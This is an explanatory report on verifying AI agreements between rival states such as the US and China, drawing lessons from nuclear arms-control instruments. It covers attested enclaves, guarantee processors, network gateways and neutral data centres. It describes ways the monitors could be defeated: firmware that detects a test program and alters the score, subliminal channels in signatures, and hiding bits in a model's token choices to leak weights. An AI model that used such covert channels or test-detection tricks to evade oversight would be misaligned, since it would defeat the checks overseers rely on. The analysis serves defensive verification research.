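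A vendor that fears for its reputation still has good reason to guard its keys against its own staff. It could require several people to approve each certificate, and it could keep records that none of them can erase. An agency would then have to recruit more people, any of whom might talk. These precautions would do little against a government order, because the company's leaders could tell everyone involved to approve the certificate.

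## How nuclear arms control handled equipment from the other side

Because commercial reputation can't guarantee that a vendor will refuse to cheat, rival states may have to use equipment that at least one of them distrusts. Nuclear powers have worked on this problem since the 1970s. Their treaties have used plenty of measuring equipment, but mostly on things that neither side minded showing the other. Devices that measure a secret and reveal only the result, as an enclave would in an AI test, have not been used outside trials.

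### Two demands on one device

Suppose Russian inspectors want to confirm that a sealed container in an American facility holds a nuclear warhead. The inspectors need to establish that the radiation detector's readings are accurate, which engineers call authentication. The United States, as both the inspected state and the host, needs to establish that the detector is safe to use near a warhead and leaks no secrets. This is called certification, and it is unrelated to vendor certificates. Authentication corresponds to the integrity that an enclave is meant to provide, and certification to the confidentiality.

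It is fairly easy to satisfy either the inspectors or the hosts alone, according to *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012). If Russian inspectors build the detector, they can trust its readings, but their American hosts will worry about a hidden recorder. If the Americans build it, they know what it records, but the Russians have little reason to believe its readings. When the host owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room, "you can design a machine that always gives you a green light", said the arms control researcher Alexander Glaser (quoted in Princeton Engineering, 2019).

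Private checks of the detector can't reassure both sides, because each wants to be the last to check it. If the Russians take it away to examine it, they could add a transmitter before bringing it back. If the Americans then check it again in private, they could undo whatever reassured the Russians.

### What treaties have used

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure nuclear material at civilian sites and keep those sites under surveillance. MacArthur and colleagues explain that in most of these inspections, the inspecting side designs and builds the equipment, and the host can then certify it. Hosts can accept this because the readings contain no weapon secrets.

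The treaties between Washington and Moscow mainly limited missiles and other ways of delivering warheads. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that some relied on satellites, while others added on-site inspections that mostly involved simple measurement. New START, in force from 2011 to 2026, let inspectors use neutron readings to confirm that an object on a missile was non-nuclear, as the host had declared, and a reading that found nothing did not reveal any warhead's design.

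According to Baker, the strongest verification system of each kind has had no known major failure. An earlier version of the IAEA's system repeatedly missed secret nuclear facilities, and Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. But that version focused on facilities that states had declared, so the misses do not show that anyone had rigged the instruments. The record is good for simple instruments with open readings, but it is weak evidence that a state could trust a closed device containing the other side's secrets.

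### Showing only a yes or no

Inspectors who saw a warhead's full radiation readings could work out details of its design. Since about 1990, researchers have tried to prevent this with information barriers, which are sealed systems that analyse the readings internally and display only a yes or no. An enclave for AI tests has the same purpose, but it has to protect both sides' secrets because the Chinese evaluators in the running example, unlike warhead inspectors, bring secrets of their own in the form of test questions.

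The device can reach its answer in two ways. In the attribute method, it checks for agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. In the template method, it compares the object with a recording of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Inspectors might get that warhead by choosing a missile at random and watching the host remove its warhead. Templates allow simpler detectors and shorten measurements from hours to a few minutes, but the recording is itself secret, and someone has to store it.

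### The Trilateral Initiative

The American and Russian energy ministers and the head of the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative on 17 September 1996 (Nicholas, 2023, *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years at the U.S.-RF-IAEA Trilateral Initiative*). They wanted the agency to be able to verify plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons without learning how the weapons worked. Shea (2001) noted in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that the parties had made no legal commitment.

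American laboratories demonstrated a first prototype in June 1999 and built a second the following summer. Technical experts from all three parties also provisionally agreed on requirements for a device called the AVNG, to be built in Russia. According to *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001), the AVNG would check that plutonium was present, that it had less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239 (as in weapons), and that its mass exceeded a threshold the parties had not yet agreed on.

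The AVNG would store its software in read-only memory and its secret readings in memory that loses its contents without power. If anyone opened the device during a secret measurement, a separate circuit would cut the power.

The AVNG had an open mode, which displayed full readings from unclassified plutonium so that inspectors could check the system, and a secure mode for classified items. The computers that analysed the readings received no signal showing which mode was on, so Langner and colleagues argue that inspectors could expect them to behave the same way in both. This was a sensible precaution, but unclassified samples may be quite unlike a weapon component, so rigged software could perhaps recognise the component from its radiation alone and behave differently.

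Secrecy also made faults hard to repair. Both American prototypes had intermittent problems that appeared only in secure mode, when engineers could not see diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host private access to error codes, through a one-way link that would reassure inspectors that the host was not tampering. The initiative ended in 2002 as politics changed in both countries. Work on the AVNG continued, and its developers demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but no inspector has used it under a treaty.

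### Britain and Norway

The UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, was the first attempt by a nuclear-armed state and a state without nuclear weapons to develop such methods together. In a 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, Britain played a nuclear-armed host called Torland and Norway played the inspecting state, Luvania. According to slides from the UK government (2012), the host insisted on supplying and operating the equipment but agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection.

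According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the hosts would not, for security reasons, give the Norwegian inspectors plans of the building or explain how the warhead container was made. The inspectors couldn't judge how well their seals would work on the container, and they wondered whether the host could use something in the room to fool the detector. Even a detector that nobody had tampered with would not have resolved that doubt. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would have a similar problem if they were not allowed to see what was connected to the server.

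The two countries also designed an information barrier together. It ran on batteries, used ordinary commercial components, and checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded a threshold. The team tested it in 2012 on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, with European inspectors present, then improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014. They wrote one version of the software in a high-level programming language and another in assembly code, which is much closer to the instructions a processor carries out. They wanted to see which would be easier to authenticate.

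Norway and the United Kingdom stress that the device is a research tool. They had not settled how to interpret its result for an unknown object in a real facility. The device also could not solve the initialisation problem of confirming that an object entering the inspection is what the host says it is. Inspectors verifying AI agreements have the same problem with the model a laboratory submits.

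### Sandia's template device

Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, built the best-known template device, the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS). It has two computers in a tamper-proof enclosure and reduces the gamma radiation from an object to fewer than 20 numbers, which it compares with the template. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) notes that early versions used a commercial signal analyser outside the enclosure. Later versions used a custom analyser inside it.

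Tolk's 2007 slides, *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, describe Sandia's general approach to checking such devices. All source code should be open to inspection. Buyers should get the parts anonymously where they can, so that an adversary doesn't know which ones to alter. They should buy the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, in the same way. Inspectors should then use X-rays and microscopes to compare the hardware with a trusted copy.

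Anonymous buying would also help with AI chips, since the vendor could not single out the inspectors' processors. But it would not help if the vendor had altered every chip or kept a copy of every chip's secret.

Tolk warns that ordinary testing will not find a hidden switch, a feature that makes a device work correctly during tests but give false results in real use. Firmware that interferes only with an agreed AI test program would be such a switch.

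### A message inside a signature

Treaty monitors also need to trust data from sensors they leave in the other state's territory. Encrypting the data would make it hard for the host to forge, but would also prevent the host from seeing what the sensor was sending. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, spent years on this problem and found that a digital signature can also conceal a message.

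Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, traces the discovery of these channels to a plan the United States considered in 1978. The plan would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Equipment in each silo would report whether a missile was there. To assure the Soviets that the reports were genuine, a Soviet-built module would sign them with signatures the Americans could not forge.

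Some signature schemes allow many valid signatures for the same message. If the module could choose among 1,024 signatures whenever it reported a missile, its choice could carry ten bits of information, enough to identify any one of the 1,000 silos. The Soviets could then learn which silo to target, while the Americans would see only a correct signature on a permitted report. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

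The first such hidden channels carried only a couple of bits, but by 1998 popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred. Malicious firmware could use the same kind of trick to hide 48 bytes in an AMD attestation. The United States never adopted the silo plan, reportedly because of its cost. Simmons wrote his account about 20 years later, and some details of the plan remain uncertain, but the mathematics does not depend on them.

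In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), he proposed that each party contribute its own authentication device and that sensor data pass through all of them. Nobody can forge a reading undetected unless every party colludes, so each party has to trust only the device it supplied. Every party can read all of the data.

Simmons presented this as a complete technical solution, but he assumed that the sensor was sound and considered only tampering with its data. In the running example, devices from both states could sign the test score after it left the enclave, which would stop anyone from changing it later. But if the enclave were an imitation, both devices would sign a false score. The method also requires that nothing be secret, so it cannot be used on the weights and questions.

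### Processors that predate the problem

Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that 30 years of research had produced no information barrier that both a host and an inspector would accept. They blamed a lack of trust in the electronics. Most projects had aimed for simplicity, but many of the devices contained commercial operating systems or chips with closed designs.

| Prototype | Main processor | Clock speed | Operating system |
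|---|---|---|---|
| American attribute system | Intel 386 and 486 | 25 and 66 MHz | ROM-DOS and Windows |
| Later version of TRIS | AMD 586 | 133 MHz | ROM-DOS |
| UK–Norway device | ATmega 2560 | 16 MHz | Custom software |
| Kütt and Glaser's first device | Xilinx Zynq | 866 MHz | Linux |
| Kütt and Glaser's second device | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe's built-in software |

Their second device used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s with a 6502 processor designed in the 1970s. Its makers could hardly have planned a backdoor for a warhead inspection that nobody had yet imagined. The processor has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed it, reconstructed its whole circuit and built a working replica from individual transistors.

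The device sorts gamma rays into 12 energy ranges and compares the count in each range, *M*, with the count in the template, *T*:

χ² = sum over the 12 ranges of (*M* − *T*)² / *T*

A small total means the object resembles the template. Kütt and Glaser used weak radioactive sources as stand-ins for warheads, with cobalt-60 as the valid object and the same source plus a little caesium-137 as the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the totals were clearly distinct. The software took up only about 4,000 bytes.

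Manufacturers still make the 6502, so inspectors would have to confirm that a particular chip was old or that its circuit matched the original, perhaps with an X-ray microscope. The chip's age also gives no assurance about the two new circuit boards that connect the detector to the computer, although their designs are public. Each measurement ends after 262,144 counts, which takes two to three minutes. Tolk warned that a short counting time could reveal a stronger source, so a version for real warheads would need to display its result after a fixed time.

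### Choosing among duplicate units

Each side wants to be the last to examine the measuring device in private, and MacArthur and colleagues address this by making several copies. The two states design the device together and share the building and testing as far as they can, and the host then certifies each copy. The inspectors randomly pick one copy for the measurement and others to take home and dismantle. The host knows that every copy is safe, and the inspectors know that the host could not predict which one they would use.

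Suppose there are 20 units, the host has secretly altered 4, and the inspectors open 10. With so few units, it is easy to calculate the odds exactly. The first altered unit has a 10 in 20 chance of being among those left unopened. If it is, the second has a 9 in 19 chance, and so on:

chance of missing all four = 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 × 7/17 ≈ 4.3%

The inspectors therefore have about a 96% chance of catching at least one altered unit. To benefit from cheating, the host also needs the inspectors to choose an altered unit for the measurement.

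| Altered units among 20 | Chance that inspectors catch at least one | Chance that they use an altered unit and catch none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 76% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 96% | 1.7% |

A host that alters one unit is ten times as likely to be caught as to succeed, and altering more units raises its risk of being caught. As with sampling chips, the inspectors must be able to recognise an alteration. They must also guard both the chosen unit and the ones they take home, so that nobody swaps them after the draw.

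Units for examination have to be selected before the measurement. Tolk notes that once a unit has measured a sensitive object, inspectors can't take it away for examination because it might still contain secrets. The host therefore keeps the unit used for the measurement, and the inspectors have to judge it by examining other units of the same kind.

MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both states want the agreement to succeed, and don't consider the case where one doesn't. Random selection still helps if a state intends to cheat, but that state might not cooperate on the design or on guarding the units.

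### How AI servers differ

Random selection is the method best suited to AI verification, since the two states could draw a test server from a batch before either side loads its secrets. But opening the other servers to inspect their chips would be far harder. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many as a 6502 processor. If the states bought 20 servers with eight GPUs each and opened ten, they would have to examine 80 GPUs. At the speed of the 2023 imaging study, one microscope would need about 280 years to photograph just the transistor layers.

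States that want to check every AI chip, not just a few test servers, would have far more hardware to cover. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest testing about one finished device in a thousand. This would give a 63% chance of catching a cheat who had altered 1,000 chips, but almost no chance if only one had been altered.

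Old processors can't do the main work either. A 6502 can do perhaps 10,000 small multiplications a second, so a model with 8 billion parameters would take about nine days to produce each word, even if the computer had enough memory. The 6502 could do a smaller job, such as screening the results that leave the building. Harack and colleagues likewise propose narrow-purpose verification hardware for data centres.

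After a warhead inspection, the host can keep the device used to inspect the warhead because all the secrets in it belong to the host. A used AI server may contain traces of both the laboratory's weights and the evaluators' questions, so neither side could safely let the other keep it. They would have to wipe it under a procedure that both trusted, lock it up under joint seals until the next test, or destroy it together. Destroying it is the safest choice and is probably affordable for a few tests a year, though not for routine checks of a whole data centre.

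Commercial secrecy is another difference. The British and Norwegian governments could publish their device's circuit diagrams because no company's profits depended on them. Jointly designing a competitive AI chip would mean sharing Nvidia's trade secrets with a rival state's engineers. A small security chip or monitoring device would be a more realistic joint project.

Updates are also a problem. The AVNG's designers could freeze its software permanently because the properties of the plutonium it measured would not change. Inspectors of AI will need security fixes, and new kinds of models may need new drivers and firmware. Each update would require the two states to repeat at least part of the authentication and certification.

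Nuclear negotiators could also count on reciprocity. MacArthur and colleagues expect a host not to abuse its position because it will be the inspecting side on the next visit. This restraint is weaker if both states' tests run on American chips, because China would not get the same opportunity to cheat when the roles were reversed. China could restore the balance by refusing any design it could not examine, since MacArthur and colleagues point out that a device will not be used unless it satisfies both sides.

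Baker is more optimistic about AI, arguing that preparation could reduce the main foreseeable difficulties of hardware-based verification to a level that nuclear arms control managed successfully. But one preparation he requires is a secure way to check AI hardware without exposing secrets, and more than 30 years of research have not solved the equivalent problem for warheads.

His advice to begin with a limited system is easier to follow. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Washington and Moscow, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, where the stakes were higher. Two states could similarly begin with AI models that are a few years old, whose weights would be worth little to a thief, and use questions they could accept being leaked.

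## Arrangements a rival state might accept

The two states could start with older models and expendable questions, which would limit the harm from a dishonest vendor. For newer models, they would want to depend less on Intel and Nvidia. They could give the vendors' attestations less weight, take away the vendors' control of firmware, check American chips against Chinese ones, or surround the chips with their own devices and walls.

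### Attestation as one piece of evidence

The simplest arrangement keeps the existing vendors but treats a chip's attestation as partial evidence rather than proof. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, and security features in AI chips are only one of them. The others include network taps, power meters, interviews and intelligence work.

Suppose Chinese analysts think there is an even chance that the American model breaks the agreed rule. They also think that, if it does, there is a 10% chance that Intel would help forge a pass. If a compliant model always passes, the chance that a model with a passing report breaks the rule is:

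(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

If a separate check would miss a violation 30% of the time, and the model passes that check too, the chance of an undetected violation falls to about 3%. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests one such check for a model already on sale, in which the evaluators repeat their tests through the model's public interface and see whether it performs similarly. The laboratory would see those questions, so the evaluators would have to use ones they don't need to keep secret.

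Additional evidence helps only with integrity, because it can't undo a leak. Vendor attestation is therefore best suited to claims that involve no valuable secrets, such as which software version a data centre is running.

### Taking firmware approval away from the vendor

For more valuable models, the states could change the signing keys, as discussed earlier, on a batch of test servers. New firmware would then need approval from the inspecting state, as Baker and colleagues suggest, or from both states.

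China's engineers would have to understand any code they approved. Baker and colleagues note that the Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, in which people have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in recent years. But a hypervisor, the program that keeps virtual machines apart, can have only tens of thousands of lines, and an operating system built just for verification could leave out most of what Linux does. Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that such small programs meet their specifications, and progress in AI could make those proofs easier. Intel and Nvidia would still have to disclose the source code of their own firmware.

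Joint approval would not remove anything the vendor had already built in, or stop the vendor from using stored copies of the chips' secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore treat secure key generation as a separate problem.

Requiring two signatures also gives each state a veto. Harack and colleagues discuss the same problem with licences that a chip needs to keep running. If issuing a licence requires all five keys, held in five places, anyone who destroys one key blocks every future licence. The two states could give a third key to a neutral country and accept any two signatures, so that firmware could still be approved if one key were lost. But the neutral country and China could then approve firmware that leaked the American laboratory's weights, so the laboratory would have good reason to refuse this arrangement.

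### The same test on American and Chinese chips

The two states could also run each test on two servers, one with Intel and Nvidia chips and one with Hygon and Huawei chips, and accept a score only if both servers produced it. Baker and colleagues mention using devices from several suppliers as a way to detect backdoors, provided the suppliers have not coordinated.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has compromised the American machine and a 20% chance that someone has compromised the Chinese one, and that these risks are independent. Suppose also that a compromised machine can both forge a score and leak secrets. Forging an agreed score requires both machines, but a leak requires only one, because both machines receive the weights and the questions:

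chance that both are compromised = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

chance that at least one is compromised = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28

| Arrangement | Chance of a forged result | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| American machine only | 10% | 10% |
| Chinese machine only | 20% | 20% |
| Both machines, with matching scores required | 2% | 28% |

The two states would see this trade-off differently. For China, adding a Chinese machine reduces the risk of forgery and adds little risk from leaks, because the machine would leak to Beijing, which already has the questions. The American laboratory has little to fear from a leak to its own government, but adding a Chinese machine creates a 20% chance that the laboratory's weights reach China.

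The risks may not be independent either. An American host could physically attack both machines. Both might run the same open-source software with the same flaw. Hygon's processors descend from an AMD design, and American intelligence has broken into Huawei before. If a single cause had a 5% chance of compromising both machines, and each machine's total risk stayed the same, the chance of a forged result would rise from 2% to about 6%.

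When the scores differ, the states still cannot tell who cheated, or whether anyone did. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, which can change one word of a model's answer and then everything after it. If a model fails the test by giving useful help on more than 5 of 100 dangerous questions, it might score 5 on one machine and pass, then score 6 on the other and fail, even if nobody tampered with either machine. The states could ignore small differences, but then they would also ignore a cheat who changed the score by the same amount.

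A government with something to hide could also cause a mismatch on purpose. If the American model fails, a compromised American machine can't produce an agreed pass, but it can deny China an agreed failure by reporting a pass. The states would need to decide in advance how to respond to a mismatch. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings in order of severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the chips, and partial penalties.

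Aarne and Petrie suggest duplicating only the security processor. Each bloc would build one to the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. This would greatly reduce the risk of leaks, because a compromised processor could send out only what the uncompromised one also sent. Either side could still stop a test by making its processor disagree. Both sides would also need to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc.

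### A separate processor around the AI chip

Nvidia's GPUs are so complex that building something simpler around them may be easier than establishing that they are safe. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, open-source chip called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which would encrypt it and sign statements about what the AI chip had done. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the enclosure would erase the secrets on both chips, including the signing key.

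The states would then rely on the guarantee processor's key instead of Nvidia's. A hidden function in the GPU could no longer contact anyone directly, but it could still produce wrong results, so the states would have to repeat some of the calculations on other hardware.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. Aarne and Petrie add that a very suspicious state might accept only a processor that the rivals designed together from scratch, since reviewers can miss a subtle weakness in an existing design. In late 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that adding such processors and enclosures to existing hardware would take one to three years.

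Baker and colleagues describe a lower-technology alternative in which the inspecting state brings its own computers and the inspected state controls the building. If China inspected an American laboratory, Chinese staff would supply, guard and operate a server in an inner room. American staff would control the outer room, block cables and radio signals, and search everyone who left. China would not have to trust Intel, and the laboratory would rely on American security, not on Huawei, to keep its model weights from leaving. But the United States would have little protection against a forged failing score, because China would control the machine that produced it.

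### Network taps without a shared processor

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a way to record a data centre's traffic without either state having to trust a processor supplied by the other. The recording is meant to reveal undeclared work. In the running example, it could help China check that the laboratory serves its customers the same model it submitted for testing.

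Every network connection between the data centre and the outside world would pass through a gateway device. The device would compute hashes of the traffic and send only the hashes to China, while the laboratory kept the traffic. China could later choose some hashes at random and require the laboratory to send the matching data to a separate secure facility. The laboratory could not substitute other data, because its hash would not match the one China had received.

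The odds are calculated the same way as for sampling chips. With 3,200 checks, China would have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting that affected one record in 1,000.

Either state might try to use the gateway to send secret messages. Network packets contain some numbers that can take almost any value, such as the starting number a connection uses to order its packets. The laboratory could hide data in these numbers, much as Simmons showed for digital signatures, so the gateway replaces them with random ones. But if one state chose the replacements, it could hide messages in them too.

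The two states generate the random numbers together. Each state's device commits to a number without revealing it, and the devices reveal their numbers only after both have committed. The gateway combines the numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they are the same. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Neither state can steer the result, because each had to fix its own number before seeing the other's. Both can watch the outgoing traffic to confirm that the gateway used the agreed numbers.

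The gaps between packets could carry a message as well, so the gateway holds the packets and releases them on a fixed schedule.

China supplies the processor that computes the hashes, and the laboratory needs to know that the processor sends nothing else. An optical splitter, a passive part that divides the light in a fibre, gives the laboratory a copy of everything the processor sends to China. The laboratory can recompute each hash and compare it with the copy. Isolators, which let light through in only one direction, stop the laboratory from using its branch of the fibre to interfere with China's. The laboratory also runs a device that evens out the timing of the hashes, and a second splitter lets China check that this device has not altered them.

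Each state thus relies on its own processors and on the physics of light. Harack and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement in which each state installs its own recording system at the same point. They add that a third system from a credible outside supplier could help, with an automatic alert if the records disagreed.

The gateway design assumes that information can leave the data centre only through the gateway. Inspectors would have to rule out hidden radios, signals sent through power lines, and messages carried by changes in heat. The design does not limit secret messages coming in, because customers can write whatever they like in their requests.

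The biggest remaining leak is in the model's answers. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and often chooses among several plausible ones at random. China could rerun the model with the same random choices and compare the results, but small rounding differences mean that it could not insist on a perfect match. The paper estimates that a cheat could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second:

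200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leak in just over two days. This is the worst case, in which the data centre runs at full capacity and the cheat controls every answer. Software that makes a model's output exactly repeatable could reduce the leak to near zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek published such software in 2026 for one of its leading models, reportedly with little loss of speed.

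Nobody has built the complete gateway, although engineers have built its main parts for other uses. The researchers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya, the lead author, has also outlined a broader system for rival states in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and asks specialists to point out its mistakes.

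For a state worried about chip vendors, the main gap comes after the gateway has recorded the traffic, when someone must rerun the chosen work and test the model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* leaves both jobs to the separate secure facility, where the chips would process the laboratory's weights and the evaluators' questions. But the paper offers two ways to rerun the work without trusting those chips. The states could use the same type of chip behind similar taps, or write software that imitates the original chip's arithmetic exactly. China could run that software on its own processors. A mismatch would then be much more suspicious, because rounding could no longer explain it.

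### A neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues would put the secure facility in a country not closely aligned with either rival, or under an international institution. Both states would inspect the building and its computers and monitor them continuously, and normally nothing could enter or leave without both states' agreement. Each might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines if it feared an attack. The facility could operate without a network connection, and a human assessor inside could signal a pass or fail with a flag that both sides could see from a distance.

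This would remove the American host, which is central to most of the frauds described so far. Intel could still certify a false key, but nobody could replace the real server with an imitation while Chinese guards were watching it. It would be very hard for malicious firmware to send the weights or questions out of an isolated building.

Even in a neutral building, a chip's firmware could recognise the agreed test program and change the score. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the states would need confidence that no company in the supply chain had introduced a vulnerability, and names Nvidia, TSMC, Intel and the memory maker Micron. It warns that building that confidence could take years of collaboration, but says several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the AI chips are insecure.

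Running each test on both countries' chips would make more sense in the isolated building than in an American data centre. A cheat would have to compromise both machines to forge matching scores, and the building's isolation would make it much harder for either machine to leak information. This looks like the strongest arrangement that uses existing chips, although it would not settle what to do if the scores differed.

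The host country would add a new risk. It could seize the building by force or threaten to close it, and its politics could change. Crypto AG's customers learned that a company based in a neutral country can have owners who aren't neutral. Harack and colleagues suggest using several facilities in different countries so that no single host has much leverage. They also ask how the states could monitor a building with no connection to the outside, since the monitoring equipment has to send its results to someone. They think construction could start immediately, but say the main technical barriers are security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

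### What researchers and governments have said

| Source | View of existing chip security | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Probably possible to get round, but perhaps good enough | Several independent layers, starting with interviews and whistleblower programmes |
| Harack and colleagues | May not withstand a state with strong cyber skills | A neutral data centre, with enclaves and network taps as two separate sources of evidence |
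| Aarne and Petrie | Commercial designs probably have important weaknesses | An open guarantee processor, perhaps designed jointly |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | May be too weak against a well-resourced state | Human inspectors where the technology is not ready |

All four papers consider existing chips too uncertain to be the only safeguard between rival states. They disagree more about what should replace them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is the most open to using people instead of technology, for example by having inspectors live at a data centre with limited contact with home. The drawback, as Harack and colleagues point out, is that nobody can erase what an inspector remembers.

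Chinese researchers have supported verification in general terms. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, calls for independent checks that do not expose model weights or trade secrets. Dong asks whether trust should depend on unproven goodwill or on "mechanisms that leave deception harder and more costly". Vendor attestation only partly meets that standard, because it makes deception harder for the host but not for the vendor's government. Dong also thinks it naive to expect verification to remove all politics from technology.

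Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, two years after the last one. Neither government appears to have said publicly whether it would accept an attestation that depends on the other's chip companies. Both have purchasing rules that keep many of the other country's products out of state facilities, which suggests they would be cautious at first.

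### What it means to accept an arrangement

A state can accept an arrangement it does not fully trust if it prefers that arrangement, with its risks, to the alternative. The alternative might be no agreement, or a simpler agreement that relies on satellites and spies.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) describes two alternatives for states that want to restrain AI but don't trust the monitoring of chips. They could show each other everything their chips are doing, which would expose secrets, or switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm it, which would give up all the income from running AI models. A government facing that choice might accept an enclave it considers flawed, but one that believes it is winning the race and would be content with no agreement can demand much stronger guarantees.

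Barnett notes that states may abandon mutual verification if they merely think subversion is likely enough. Even if Intel's chips had not been subverted, the arrangement would fail unless Chinese officials could be persuaded of that.

Time also affects what a state will accept. Harack and colleagues think engineers could build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months, whereas new security features inside AI chips would take years to spread. After a serious AI accident, two governments might accept jointly guarded Intel and Nvidia servers as a temporary measure, even if both would reject them as a permanent one.

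A state may also accept more risk if it can leave the agreement easily. If the test servers are on its own territory and under its own keys, it loses little by withdrawing when it suspects fraud. But its rival then has less reason to believe it will stay. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could gradually move more of their AI computing into neutral data centres, in step, so that both would lose more by leaving.
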